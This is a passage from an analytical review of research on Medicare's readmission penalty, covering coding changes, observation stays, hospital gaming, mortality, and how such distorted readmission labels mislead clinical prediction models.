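When only nine diagnoses are counted, readmissions for the target conditions still fell 0.54 percentage points a year faster than before the law, or 1.35 points over the 30 months before penalties began. Better care may explain some of this extra fall, but Ody and colleagues doubted that the penalty caused it, because readmissions also fell among patients the penalty didn't cover.

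The size of any remaining effect depends on whether researchers compare percentage points or percentages. If readmissions fell by a tenth everywhere, a group starting at 20% would fall by 2 points and a group starting at 15% by 1.5. A difference-in-differences analysis in points would then show a penalty effect of half a point, although both groups improved by the same proportion. The target conditions did start from a higher rate. They improved by 0.54 points more than nontarget conditions over the 30 months, which chance is unlikely to explain. When the changes are compared as percentages, the difference shrinks to the equivalent of about 0.25 points and could easily be chance. The comparison with critical access hospitals showed no clear difference on either scale.

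The right scale is the one on which the groups would have moved in parallel if Congress had never passed the law, and nobody can observe that. Ody and colleagues concluded that the penalty either had no effect or reduced readmissions throughout the system by roughly half as much as earlier studies had estimated.

Their 48% can't simply be added to the 55% that Sabbatini and colleagues removed by counting observation stays, because the first is a share of the acceleration after the law and the second is a share of the total fall between two periods. Sabbatini's team also adjusted for recorded illnesses, so their estimate of the fall may include some coding drift.

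### Two studies that found almost no effect

Other researchers agree that the lists grew but dispute that this changed the adjusted rate much. In *Isolating Effects of Medicare Code Slot Expansion on Longitudinal Risk Assessment*, Khera, Altaf and colleagues (2019) argued that Ody's team had used too few kinds of claim. CMS draws diagnoses from hospital stays, outpatient departments and individual doctors' bills, but Ody's team did not have the doctors' bills. If a hospital claim has no room for a patient's kidney disease, her kidney specialist has probably billed for it anyway, so listing it on a longer form would add nothing to CMS's data.

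Four of the seven authors develop performance measures for CMS under contract, so they know the method well but also have an interest in the answer. They note that the designers included so many sources partly to make it harder for hospitals to influence the adjustment through their own coding.

The results fit a smaller effect better than no effect. The longer lists raised the measured risk of readmission for heart failure by 0.049 on the study's scale when only hospital claims were used, and by 0.025 when all sources were included. The estimates for heart attack and pneumonia also fell by about half. With all sources included, none of the three estimates was statistically significant, but all were above zero, and the one for heart failure narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.08).

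*Association Between Diagnosis Code Expansion and Changes in 30-Day Risk-Adjusted Outcomes* (Gilstrap, Wadhera and colleagues, 2021) covers 2.2 million hospital stays for heart attack and heart failure from 2009 to 2013. In hospital claims alone, the average number of diagnosis codes per heart-failure patient rose from 18.8 to 26.0 in 2011. But the average number of broad categories used in the risk adjustment rose only from 4.7 to 5.1, because many of the new codes fell in a category the patient already had. With outpatient claims included, the number of categories rose from 7.4 to 7.6.

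With ordinary logistic regression and hospital claims alone, limiting each claim to nine diagnoses made little difference to the readmission rate. By 2013, the rates with and without the limit differed by 0.19 points for heart attack and 0.10 points for heart failure. Neither difference was significant, and the trends before and after 2011 did not differ significantly either.

Gilstrap and colleagues got a similar result with CMS's own method, but that method would have given much the same result however much coding had changed nationwide. CMS multiplies each hospital's ratio of predicted to expected readmissions by that year's unadjusted national rate, so the results follow the unadjusted trend over time, as MedPAC explains for the matching measure of deaths. The ordinary regression is therefore the stronger evidence against Ody's estimate.

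Ody's team found the 48% error using one set of claims and one model, built to match earlier studies of the penalty, so the error can differ in other analyses of Medicare data. A researcher who also has the doctors' bills should expect a smaller error.

### MedPAC's reply from the unadjusted rates

The dispute about risk scores doesn't affect the raw readmission rate, which is the share of patients readmitted. MedPAC compared how many percentage points the raw and risk-adjusted rates fell between 2010 and 2016.

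| Condition | Raw fall | Adjusted fall | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 3.0 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Heart failure | 2.2 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Pneumonia | 1.7 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Conditions outside the HRRP | 0.7 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

Raw readmission rates, which aren't adjusted for coded diagnoses, fell for every target condition and by more than they did for other conditions, so changes in coding can't explain the whole decline. Some of the raw decline, though, came from patients who returned to the hospital but were kept under observation, and so weren't counted as readmitted. These are MedPAC's corrected figures. It first reported that the raw rate for all conditions had fallen from 16.7% to 15.0%, but it had missed readmissions that occurred after the end of fiscal 2016. The correct rate for 2016 was 15.6%.

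The last column includes the effect of changes in recorded severity, whether patients were actually sicker or only coded as sicker. MedPAC accepts that some of this effect came from coding, and its figures for 2008 to 2010 illustrate it. The raw readmission rate for all conditions was 16.7% in both 2008 and 2010, yet adjusted rates were already falling. Hospitals had begun to code more fully after new payment groups were introduced in 2008, two years before the readmission law.

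But MedPAC also argues that patients really were sicker. Heart-failure admissions per Medicare beneficiary fell by 9.1% between 2010 and 2017, which suggests that doctors were treating the milder cases outside hospital. Over the same period, the share of admitted heart-failure patients who went home without nursing support fell from 49.1% to 45.1%, while more went to hospices, to nursing facilities or home with a visiting nurse. Where a patient goes after discharge doesn't depend on how many diagnoses the hospital lists. But these shifts are modest, and hospice care could have become more common for other reasons. The patients' average age rose by only 0.3 years.

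The pattern across conditions supports MedPAC's view. The raw and adjusted falls differed most for conditions outside the HRRP. In Sabbatini's data, hospitals also put many low-risk patients with those conditions under observation instead of admitting them, so the remaining inpatients would have been sicker, not just coded as sicker.

As a further test, MedPAC looked at heart attacks. Doctors have little discretion over whether to admit someone with a heart attack, so the mix of patients should have stayed much the same. If hospitals were only listing more diagnoses, the adjusted rate for heart attack should still have diverged from the raw rate. Instead, the two fell by similar amounts, the raw rate from 19.0% to 15.9% and the adjusted rate from 19.2% to 15.8%. MedPAC infers that the wider gaps for heart failure and pneumonia at least partly reflected real changes in the mix of patients.

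The inference is reasonable but not secure. Gilstrap's team found that diagnosis codes for heart-attack patients also jumped by 39% in 2011, so coding did change for this group. That change evidently had little effect on MedPAC's adjustment, which sorts patients into severity groups instead of using CMS's regression. It might have affected another model more. The test would also miss coding drift if heart-attack patients were becoming slightly healthier, because the two effects would cancel out.

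After 2014, the raw readmission rate for heart failure stayed between 21.3% and 21.6% until 2017, while the risk-adjusted rate kept falling. All the apparent progress in those years came from a rise in the expected number of readmissions. MedPAC thinks some of the progress was real, because better care offset the effect of sicker patients, but says it is difficult to discern exactly how much.

### When pneumonia became lung disease

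Coding can also change which group a patient belongs to. When a patient had both a flare-up of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) and a lung infection such as pneumonia, hospitals used to list first whichever illness was chiefly responsible for the admission. Late in 2016, the American Hospital Association's coding guide began requiring them to list COPD first. According to MedPAC, admissions with a main diagnosis of COPD rose by 71,000 between 2016 and 2017, and those with a main diagnosis of pneumonia fell by 50,000.

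Recorded death rates then went up in both groups. According to MedPAC, this was probably because the patients who moved were at lower risk than most pneumonia patients but at higher risk than most patients with chronic lung disease.

| | Before | After 100 patients move |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 160 deaths in 1,000 (16.0%) | 150 deaths in 900 (16.7%) |
| Chronic lung disease | 80 deaths in 1,000 (8.0%) | 90 deaths in 1,100 (8.2%) |
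| Both together | 240 deaths in 2,000 (12.0%) | 240 deaths in 2,000 (12.0%) |

Of the 100 patients who move, 10 die. Moving them raises the death rate in both the pneumonia group and the other group, though no patient's chance of dying has changed. When MedPAC combined the two real groups, mortality fell only from 14.0% in 2016 to 13.9% in 2017. At the end of 2017 the instructions changed again, and hospitals could once more list pneumonia first.

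The extra deaths recorded under pneumonia came from a coding instruction unrelated to the readmission penalty. Someone who looked at pneumonia alone might have blamed the penalty, since critics were already warning that hospitals might turn away patients who needed a bed. Both illnesses are target conditions, so the instruction also changed which patients CMS counted in each group when it calculated readmission ratios.

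### Wrong labels and changing inputs

Coding drift and observation stays damage different parts of the data. An observation stay makes the returning heart-failure patient's label wrong. Adding kidney disease to her claim leaves the label right but changes an input that a model uses to predict her return or to adjust the hospital's rate.

The longer claim form does not invalidate 2010 labels that record whether individual patients were readmitted. But a model trained on those labels may predict too many readmissions when it runs on 2012 claims, because those claims list more diagnoses for similar patients. If a model is instead trained to predict each month's adjusted readmission rate, the label itself drifts, because the expected number of readmissions is part of its formula. An auditor could check every readmission against the patients' charts and find no errors, even though the adjusted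 rate had drifted.

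## Did hospitals game the penalty, and did care improve?

Hospitals probably responded to the penalty by admitting fewer of their own patients who came back and by giving some patients better care, most clearly after heart attacks. But most of the growth in observation stays probably had other causes, and some researchers doubt that the penalty did much at all.

Arguments about gaming often confuse whether the label's meaning changed with whether the penalty caused the change. The meaning did change, since counting observation stays shrinks the recorded fall in readmissions for target conditions from 1.48 points to 0.66, whatever led doctors to use observation more. Attributing the change to the penalty also requires evidence that observation grew most where the penalty gave hospitals a reason to use it. Some critics went further than that evidence. PNHP's *Hospitals game Medicare readmission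 rules, avoiding fines but penalizing patients* (2015), a press release from a doctors' campaign group, claimed that the penalties "induce hospitals to cheat and corrupt data on quality".

### The case against gaming

Wright and colleagues make the fullest case that hospitals did not game the penalty. In a sample of 7.2 million stays, they measured the share that were observation stays, counting first visits and returns. If the penalty had caused the growth in observation stays, that share should have risen faster for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia, which carried the penalty, than for conditions that did not.

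| Observation as a share of stays | Before the law | Law passed, no penalties yet | First two years of penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target conditions | 2.15% | 2.79% | 3.95% |
| Nontarget conditions | 4.16% | 4.57% | 5.83% |

The share rose by 1.80 points for target conditions and 1.67 points for the others. Once the penalties began, it grew 0.02 points a month faster for target conditions (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.04), which the team considered too small to matter. Hospitals penalised in the first year did not behave differently from the rest.

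The comparison looks less even in proportional terms, since observation grew by 84% for target conditions and 40% for the others. The team also excluded 96 hospitals with abnormally high observation rates, where any gaming may have been concentrated. For chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which was added to the programme later, the share rose from 8.4% to 11.9%, compared with 5.3% to 6.6% in its comparison group. The monthly growth rates did not clearly differ, but a test of growth rates can miss a one-off jump.

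Wright and colleagues also argue that gaming would have lost hospitals money, because billing a stay as observation can cut Medicare's payment for it by more than 75%, whereas the average penalty in 2018 was $217,000. But a manager deciding how to treat returning patients would compare the loss on one stay with the penalty saved on one readmission. The hospital in the earlier example earns $10,000 for a heart-failure stay and loses about $50,000 for each excess readmission. If it places a returning patient under observation, it gives up $7,500 and may save up to $50,000, so it gains on average if the chance of saving the full amount is above 15%. A hospital safely below the threshold would save nothing, and a small one would save less because CMS blends its result with the national mean. The cost argument therefore counts against the claim that every hospital gamed the penalty, but not against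 the claim that hospitals above the threshold did.

### Auditors as the other suspect

Medicare's recovery audits gave hospitals a separate reason to avoid short inpatient stays, and more money was at stake. According to Wright and colleagues, the auditors identified nearly $3.65 billion in overpayments in fiscal 2013, while readmission penalties came to $521 million in fiscal 2022. Auditors pursued short stays regardless of diagnosis, which would explain why observation stays grew for both target and nontarget conditions.

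MedPAC found that observation stays grew at a similar rate among patients who had not recently been in hospital, whose stays could not have counted as readmissions. This also suggests that the audits contributed to the growth, though MedPAC could not determine how much. Wright's team inferred the audits' role from the timing and breadth of the growth, but did not test whether the most heavily audited hospitals turned to observation more than others.

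A hospital-wide response to the penalty would produce the same pattern. If a hospital worried about readmissions opened an observation unit, or told its emergency doctors to consult a case manager before admitting anyone, observation would rise for every diagnosis, and a comparison between diagnoses would find little. Wright and colleagues reply that readmissions fell noticeably less for nontarget conditions, which suggests that hospitals concentrated on the conditions the penalty covered. But that difference appears only in inpatient readmissions. Sabbatini, who worked on both studies, had earlier counted observation stays as well and found that the fall was no smaller for nontarget conditions.

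Gupta found some signs of such wider effects. Hospitals cut readmissions slightly more than others if most patients in their chain went to hospitals at risk of a penalty, even if their own risk was low. Readmissions also fell for heart-rhythm disorders and stroke, which resemble the target conditions but carried no penalty, at hospitals whose rates would have been too high if CMS had penalised those conditions. Readmissions for kidney failure did not fall. If the penalty affected patients outside the target conditions, Wright's comparison understates its effect.

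### Hospitals and their own returning patients

Gupta compared hospitals rather than diagnoses. He used each hospital's earlier record to estimate its chance of a penalty, then examined whether readmissions fell more at hospitals with a higher chance. In the published article, he attributes two-thirds of the fall in readmissions to hospitals' responses. About half of that part came from better care, and the rest from selective admission of returning patients.

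Selective admission means that a hospital becomes less likely to admit patients who return to its emergency department. In *The Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (2018), a summary of a conference talk, Gupta reports that hospitals became much less likely to readmit their own patients within 30 days. They did not become less likely to admit patients who had first stayed at another hospital, whose readmission would count against that other hospital. The change seems to have come from hospitals placing more of their own patients under observation.

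This is the best evidence that the penalty itself changed the label. Audits can't easily explain it, because an auditor who objects to a short stay has no reason to care which hospital treated the patient two weeks earlier. Gupta also found that hospitals in a chain were less likely to readmit a patient who came from another hospital in the same chain. All the estimates were in that direction, but only the one for pneumonia was statistically significant.

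Gupta's appendix can be used to estimate roughly how much of the penalty's effect came from fewer patients returning at all. About two in three patients who came back were readmitted, so if returns fell by three percentage points, readmissions should fall by about two. The table compares a hospital certain to be penalised with one certain not to be. The average hospital had about an even chance of a penalty, so its changes were about half as large.

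| | Fall in readmissions (points) | Fall in patients who came back at all (points) | Share of the fall in readmissions due to fewer returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 3.5 | 2.9 | 53% |
| Heart failure | 1.0 | 0.6 | 42% |
| Pneumonia | 2.8 | 2.7 | 63% |

The share is about 55% when weighted by the number of patients. This suggests that Gupta's "about half" refers to the part of the fall that the penalty caused. On that reading, roughly a third of the whole recorded fall came from better care, a third from selective admission and a third from causes other than the penalty.

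The evidence for selective admission is stronger than the evidence for better care. As a check, Gupta estimated each hospital's penalty risk from its patients' race and poverty, which CMS's risk adjustment left out. Hospitals at higher risk still readmitted fewer of their own returning patients in all three groups, although the heart-attack result could be due to chance. But the share of patients who came back at all clearly fell only among heart-attack patients, and for heart failure the estimate pointed to a rise.

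Treatment records show a similar difference between conditions. At the average hospital, the penalty was associated with a rise of two to three percentage points in the share of heart-attack patients who received angioplasty, which opens a blocked artery, or a bed in a coronary care unit. Gupta found no such rise for heart failure, where hospitals followed recommended practice slightly less often than before. Hospital managers and doctors told him that they had mostly improved discharge planning, checks on patients' drugs and follow-up by case managers. Those changes barely show up in bills, so the claims data may miss some of the improvement.

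Gupta also found that hospitals at higher risk of a penalty did not record their patients as sicker, which is further evidence that they were not deliberately inflating diagnoses. But they did admit a smaller share of heart-failure patients at the first visit. At the average hospital, the share fell by about 0.9 percentage points from 88%. The patients who were not admitted never became index admissions, so the penalty may have caused some selection as well as reclassification.

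Charleen Hsuan's study of emergency departments in California, Florida and New York supports the finding on returning patients. Medical Xpress (2020) reports that the penalty was associated with a lower chance of readmission for recently discharged patients who came to an emergency department, even if they had conditions such as heart failure that usually call for admission.

*Association Between Financial Incentives in Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* followed hospitals from 2016 to 2019 and found that excess readmissions fell most at those that initially had the most money at stake. About a third of that relationship was regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The rest is consistent with hospitals responding to the penalty, but either better care or relabelling would produce the same pattern.

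### The case that the penalty did little

Ziedan and Kaestner (2021), in *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions?*, argue that most earlier studies, including Gupta's, can't identify the penalty's effect. Gupta's method assumes that hospitals at high and low risk of a penalty would have followed parallel trends without it. They applied a similar method year by year and found that the trends for heart attack and heart failure had diverged before penalties began, while those for pneumonia had not. Gupta reports no such divergence, so the two analyses disagree about something both could check in Medicare's data.

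They also doubt that hospitals had the means to prevent so many readmissions. If 27% of readmissions are preventable, a hospital that cuts its readmissions by 10% must prevent more than a third of the preventable ones. MedPAC estimates that only 11% are preventable, which would mean preventing nearly all of them. In one review they quote, only 5 of 16 randomised trials of ways to reduce readmissions found a significant effect. This argument counts against better care as the explanation, but not against relabelling, because a doctor can place any returning patient under observation without knowing what would have kept her well.

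Ziedan and Kaestner's own test uses the shape of the penalty, which is zero up to an excess readmission ratio of 1 and then rises. If hospitals respond to the size of the penalty, a graph of later readmissions against the ratio should also bend at 1. They found little sign of a bend and concluded that the penalty had little effect. The test has the advantage of not assuming that hospitals' readmission rates would have followed parallel trends without the penalty. But it could miss a response shared by hospitals on both sides of the threshold. A hospital with a ratio of 0.99 risks a penalty the next year, so it may behave much like one with a ratio of 1.01.

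### Day 30 and the hospital across town

A hospital can lose money if a patient returns within 30 days of discharge, but not if the patient returns later. Patients who return on day 30 should otherwise be much like those who return on day 31, so a sudden change in treatment between the two days would point to the penalty. Albritton, Belnap and Savitz (2017), in *The Effect of the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*, applied this method, called regression discontinuity, to 19,815 observation stays that followed a heart-failure admission at 419 hospitals. They measured the length of the stays because hospitals might extend them to avoid a readmission.

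Wright and colleagues found no jump overall, and none at hospitals with excess readmissions. At the other hospitals, observation stays just before the cut-off lasted about an hour longer than those just after it (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.9 hours). They had expected a larger effect at these hospitals, which they thought might have more thorough plans for avoiding readmissions. But the difference was not significant in their alternative models, so it is weak evidence of gaming. They cite a separate analysis of the same cut-off, which found that hospitals without penalties also used more observation stays just before it.

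In Gupta's data, the penalty lowered readmissions by 1.7 points in the first ten days after discharge but by only 0.2 in days 21 to 30, so the end of the window may be a poor place to look for its effect. Both figures again compare a hospital certain to be penalised with one certain not to be. The early effect is larger even in proportion to the number of readmissions in each period. This supports better care as part of the explanation, because a hospital's own treatment matters most soon after the patient goes home. A hospital that simply relabelled returning patients would have as much reason to do so on day 25 as on day 5.

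Hospitals might also have discouraged patients from coming back, so that some went to other hospitals, although those readmissions would still have counted against the first hospital. About a fifth of Medicare readmissions are to a different hospital, and that share had been growing. Islam, Morshed and colleagues (2026), in *Robust policy evaluation from large-scale observational studies*, tested whether the penalty caused the increase, using California discharge records from 2010 to 2014. They paired similar patients, calculated the highest and lowest results that any equally good set of pairs could give, and concluded that it had not. Their article replaces an earlier version that the journal is retracting because an error in its p-values had led to a wrong conclusion. The result does not support the idea that hospitals drove patients away, but it may not hold in other states.

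### Did more patients die?

A hospital that refuses to admit a patient who needs a bed may harm the patient as well as distort its records. Deaths are hard to relabel, so researchers have used them to check whether the fall in readmissions was good for patients. But hospitals still influence which deaths are counted, because the usual measures follow only patients who were admitted.

Two studies from 2018 raised concern that the penalty might be increasing deaths. Ankur Gupta (not the economist Atul Gupta) and colleagues found that the share of heart-failure patients who died within 30 days rose by 1.4 percentage points, and the share who died within a year rose by 5 points. Wadhera and colleagues, in a national study in *JAMA*, found that deaths soon after discharge rose for heart failure and pneumonia after the law passed, but not for heart attack. Most of the increase was among patients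 who had not been readmitted, so if the penalty caused those deaths, some of the patients it harmed have the "good" label.

Atul Gupta tried to explain the heart-failure result by repeating the first team's analysis on a national sample. The first team's 420 hospitals had volunteered to share data and may not have been typical. Nationally, the death rate within a year of discharge rose by 3.1 percentage points instead of 5. If the penalty was causing deaths, we would expect a larger rise at hospitals with a high risk of being penalised, but the rise was about the same there (3.0 points) as at the rest (3.2). The death rate also rose by 1.7 points among patients with unrelated conditions, which was about as large a proportional increase because their death rate started much lower. Gupta suggests that the remaining patients were sicker, because healthier people had joined private Medicare plans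 and audits had discouraged short stays.

However, in one of his own checks, he compared target with nontarget conditions instead of comparing hospitals. The share of patients who died within a year rose by 0.7 percentage points more for heart failure than for nontarget conditions, a difference unlikely to be chance. For heart attack, his main estimate implies 1.3 fewer deaths per 100 patients within a year at the average hospital. When he allows for changing local conditions in a smaller sample, the estimated reduction is about two-thirds smaller and could be chance.

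MedPAC found no compelling evidence of harm. Between 2010 and 2016, unadjusted death rates rose for heart failure but fell for heart attack and pneumonia. When adjusted for how sick patients were, death rates fell for all three. Hospitals that cut readmissions most also tended to cut deaths slightly more, and MedPAC cites another study that found no link between falling readmissions and rising deaths from heart failure. The adjusted rates are the weakest part of this case because they depend on recorded severity, which rose partly through fuller coding. MedPAC responds, as it does for readmissions, that some of the rise in severity was real.

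The penalty probably did not cause a large rise in deaths. If it had, deaths should have risen most at the hospitals most likely to be penalised, and they did not. The evidence does not rule out a small harm to heart-failure patients, the group for whom Gupta found the least improvement in care.

### Penalties distorted by healthier patients leaving

Penalties can be wrong even if every hospital keeps honest records and treats patients equally well. Chopra, Ryan and Hoffman (2026), in *Hospital Readmission Reduction Program Penalties for Hospitals With High Medicare Advantage Penetration*, studied the effect of private Medicare Advantage plans, whose share of beneficiaries grew from 19% in 2007 to 54% in 2025. These plans tend to attract people who are healthier in ways that diagnoses do not capture. The readmission ratios used to leave out private-plan patients. In areas where many healthy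 people had joined these plans, CMS therefore judged hospitals on the remaining patients, who were sicker than the risk adjustment could detect.

The researchers examined 3,203 hospitals from fiscal 2019 to 2022. They estimated how much each hospital's ratio rose with its share of private-plan patients, removed that effect and recalculated the penalties. Hospitals with the highest shares would have paid $26,915 less a year on average, and those with the lowest shares $30,736 more. Across all hospitals, the corrections came to between $284 million and $297 million a year, more than half of all penalties. CMS's peer groups, which are based on hospitals' shares of poor patients, did not reduce the distortion because those shares are only loosely related to the shares in private plans.

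The estimate assumes that the link between private-plan share and readmissions reflects hidden illness rather than worse care. The team adjusted for hospital type and local conditions such as poverty and unemployment, but could not observe hidden illness directly. The corrections to the ratios were small, at 0.6% for heart attack and 0.3% for heart failure. They had a large effect on penalties because the penalty formula magnifies small differences. Now that CMS counts private-plan patients, the distortion should shrink, because patients who change plans stay in the data.

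### Which causes can be told apart

Wright's and Gupta's results conflict less than their conclusions. Gupta's estimates imply that a hospital with an average risk of a penalty became about 1.8 points less likely to readmit one of its own returning patients. About 27 patients in 100 come back within 30 days, roughly four in five of them to the same hospital, so selective admission would remove about 0.4 readmissions per 100 discharges. Wright's extra growth of 0.02 points a month adds up to about 0.5 points over two years. The two figures are similar in size, although they measure somewhat different things and Wright's is imprecise. An effect of this size explains little of the growth in observation stays, but it could account for more than a quarter of a recorded fall of 1.48 points.

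If Gupta's method withstands Ziedan and Kaestner's criticism, comparing a hospital's own patients with those of other hospitals can separate the effect of the penalty from the effects of audits and of general changes in medicine. National trends can't, because the audits and the law came within about a year of each other, and a hospital-wide response to either would raise observation for every diagnosis. To separate the audits from the law, researchers would need to know how heavily auditors pursued each hospital.

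Claims data also can't establish intent, because a bill shows the kind of stay but not why the doctor chose it. Hospitals that treat their own returning patients differently from other hospitals' are probably responding to the penalty, whether because a manager told staff to or because case managers habitually check the date of the last discharge. Treating them differently would be gaming only if the patients were no better off for it. Some may have done just as well under observation as in an inpatient bed, and the studies of deaths are too coarse to identify those who did not.

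## What does a model learn from labels distorted in this way?

A model trained on readmission records learns how likely a patient is to have a readmission recorded. Ranking patients by that likelihood can give a different order from ranking them by their need for hospital care. The usual tests can't reveal the difference because they score the model against the same records.

### Recorded risk and true risk

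Let x stand for everything the developer's data hold about a patient at discharge, such as her age, diagnoses and hospital. The true risk, p(x), is the probability that a patient with those details will need hospital care again within 30 days. Some of these returns never appear as readmissions, because the hospital bills the stay as observation or because the patient goes to a hospital whose records the developer lacks. Let r(x) be the probability that a return goes unrecorded in this way. The recorded risk is then

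q(x) = p(x)(1 − r(x))

If 23 in 100 similar patients return and a tenth of those returns go unrecorded, the recorded risk is 23% × 0.9, or 20.7%. With enough records, a flexible model's predictions approach the recorded risk, q(x), rather than the true risk, p(x), because the data don't show which patients marked "not readmitted" came back.

The formula assumes that nobody records a readmission for a patient who did not need care. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) derives a general version without that assumption. If f(x) is the chance of such a false entry, then q(x) = p(x)(1 − r(x)) + (1 − p(x))f(x). The penalty gives hospitals no reason to invent readmissions, so the shorter formula is a reasonable approximation for Medicare's label.

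The size of r depends on which events count as needing care. In Sabbatini and colleagues' data, 5.5% of the target patients who returned before the law came back only under observation, compared with 9.1% of those who returned in the penalty period. In Wadhera and colleagues' data, which also count emergency visits, the share was 36%.

### When the ranking survives

If r, the share of events that go unrecorded, is the same for everyone, the model still ranks patients correctly by risk. With r at 10%, true risks of 30% and 20% become recorded risks of 27% and 18%. A developer who knows r can divide the recorded risks by 0.9 to recover the true ones. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) surveys the methods that rely on this. These methods treat a recorded event as reliable and every other case as unknown, since a patient without a diabetes diagnosis may never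 have been tested.

Ratios stay the same too, because 27% divided by 18% equals 30% divided by 20%. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021) uses this to compare rates of intimate partner violence, which is badly under-diagnosed, between groups of patients. Its method estimates each patient's probability only up to an unknown constant factor, which cancels when one group's rate is divided by another's. Estimating either group's rate alone requires much stronger assumptions.

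The order of patients by risk can also stay correct if r varies, provided that riskier patients are more likely to have their returns recorded. Bekker and Davis give the example of diseases with few symptoms, which doctors find harder to diagnose. Readmissions fit this pattern only partly. Doctors tend to admit the sickest of the patients who return, but the model predicts whether a patient will return at all. For some patients, the chance of a record falls as the risk of returning rises. For example, a woman with heart failure who needs a diuretic through a drip every fortnight is very likely to come back but fairly unlikely to need an inpatient bed.

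### A reversal that the usual tests miss

Suppose patients in group A have a true risk of returning to hospital of 30%, and those in group B have a true risk of 20%. Group A's hospital has a large observation unit and records only 60% of returns as readmissions, while group B's hospital records 95%. The recorded risks are 18% and 19%, so a model trained on these records ranks group B as riskier.

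In general, the order of two patients reverses when

(1 − r(A)) / (1 − r(B)) < p(B) / p(A)

Here the right-hand side is 20/30, or 0.67, and the left-hand side is 0.60/0.95, or 0.63. Hospitals differ widely in how often they use observation, but a gap in recording rates as wide as 60% to 95% would be extreme. Much smaller gaps can reverse the ranking of patients whose risks are close. If the true risks are 21% and 20%, recording rates of 90% and 95% reverse the order, because the recorded risks become 18.9% and 19.0%.

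To see how such a model would do in testing, add a large group of low-risk patients.

| Group | Patients | True risk | Returns recorded | Recorded risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 30% | 60% | 18% |
| B | 1,000 | 20% | 95% | 19% |
| C | 2,000 | 4% | 95% | 3.8% |

A model that has learned the last column perfectly is also perfectly calibrated on the recorded label. Of the patients it scores at 18%, for example, exactly 18% have a recorded readmission. Developers usually test how well a model ranks patients with the AUROC, also called the C statistic. The next table compares the model that learned the last column with one that ranks patients by true risk.

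| | Model trained on the records (B, A, C) | Model that ranks by need (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on the recorded label | 0.689 | 0.682 |
| AUROC on the true outcome | 0.687 | 0.737 |

A developer who tested both models on the records would choose the worse one. Its score of 0.69 would not look odd, because that is an ordinary result for this task. If a nurse had time to ring 1,000 patients after discharge, the chosen model would have her ring group B, where 200 people will need hospital care, instead of group A, where 300 will. The records would later seem to confirm the choice, because they would show 190 readmissions in group B and 180 in group A.

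For some purposes, q(x) is the right thing to predict. A finance officer forecasting next year's penalty needs to know which readmissions CMS will count, and a model of the recorded label predicts those. Using the same score becomes a problem when the hospital is deciding which patients a nurse should call.

More detailed data can make the reversal more likely. A model given only age and diagnosis has to average over hospitals, so it can't easily learn that one of them places many returning patients under observation. Once the developer adds the hospital's name, or a proxy for it such as the patient's postcode, the model can learn recording habits as readily as illness, and its score on the recorded label will go up.

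### Whose returns go unrecorded

Veterans' hospitals show how much r can differ between institutions. *Private-Sector Readmissions for Inpatient Surgery in Veterans Health Administration Hospitals* split 104 hospitals into halves by how many of their surgical patients' readmissions were outside the veterans' system.

| | Fewer readmissions outside | More readmissions outside |
|---|---|---|
| All readmissions | 13.9% | 13.5% |
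| Readmissions within the system | 11.6% | 9.7% |
| Share of readmissions outside the system | 16.1% | 28.6% |

The two halves had similar readmission rates when every hospital was counted, and the small difference could easily be chance. A model trained only on the veterans' system's own records would learn that patients in the second half were about a sixth less likely to be readmitted. Some gap in those records was to be expected, because the researchers chose the halves by their outside readmissions, but it did not reflect a real difference in how often patients went back to hospital.

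Recording also varies between patients. *Association of Fragmented Readmissions and Electronic Information Sharing With Discharge Destination*, a study of older adults, found that 31.6% of readmissions were to a different hospital. Patients who returned to the same hospital were slightly older and more often White (83.2%, compared with about 80% of those who went elsewhere). Based on the published shares, a label that counts only same-hospital readmissions would miss roughly 36% of Black patients' readmissions and 31% of White patients'. A model trained on that label would tend to score a Black patient about 7% lower than a White patient with the same true risk.

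The missing readmissions are at least as serious as the recorded ones. *Care fragmentation and readmission mortality and length of stay* found that 24.0% to 25.7% of US readmissions between 2018 and 2020 were to a different hospital. In 2018 and 2019, the odds of dying in hospital were 18% to 20% higher in those readmissions than in readmissions to the original hospital. Among patients readmitted with COVID-19, the share who went to a different hospital was higher, 27.3% to 31.0%, so r also changes with the illness and the year.

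A label that changes over time creates a further problem for anyone who maintains a model. A model trained on Sabbatini's data from before the law, when 5.5% of returns went unrecorded, would predict a readmission rate of about 21.5% for patients in the penalty period, while the recorded rate would be 20.65%. The standard response is to recalibrate the model by scaling its predictions down until they match the new records. This removes the only visible sign that the label has changed, and the model then counts patients who returned under observation as successes, as the data already does.

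Medicare's rules keep changing r. Sheehy and colleagues point out that CMS has removed procedures from the list of those that hospitals must perform as inpatient care, and that hospitals now finish more treatment within two midnights, so it counts as observation. They also note that operations at independent surgery centres never count as index admissions, so a model trained on Medicare's readmission data has no examples of what happens to those patients.

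### Why more records don't help

Work on label noise, the study of learning from wrong labels, sorts errors by what their rate depends on.

| Kind of noise | Example in readmission records | What a model can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | A software fault flips 5% of all entries at random | The ranking, and the best yes-or-no prediction |
| Class-dependent | Every return has the same 10% chance of going unrecorded | The ranking, and the true risks if the developer knows the rate |
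| Case-dependent | The chance depends on the hospital, the illness or the date | Neither, without further assumptions |

Even class-dependent noise does damage if its rate is unknown, as stated in the title of *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023). The Bayes classifier is the best possible yes-or-no predictor. Suppose 40% of a group of patients are recorded as returning. If a tenth of returns go unrecorded, the true risk is 44% and the best guess for each patient is that she will not return. If three tenths go unrecorded, the true risk is 57% and the best guess is that she will, even though the records are the same.

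Developers can sometimes estimate the rate from anchor points, which are cases whose true label is certain. If a developer could identify patients who were sure to return, the share of them with a recorded readmission would equal 1 − r, but hardly anyone is certain to need unplanned hospital care within a month. Even if developers found such patients, the estimate would apply only to similar patients unless the rate were the same for everyone.

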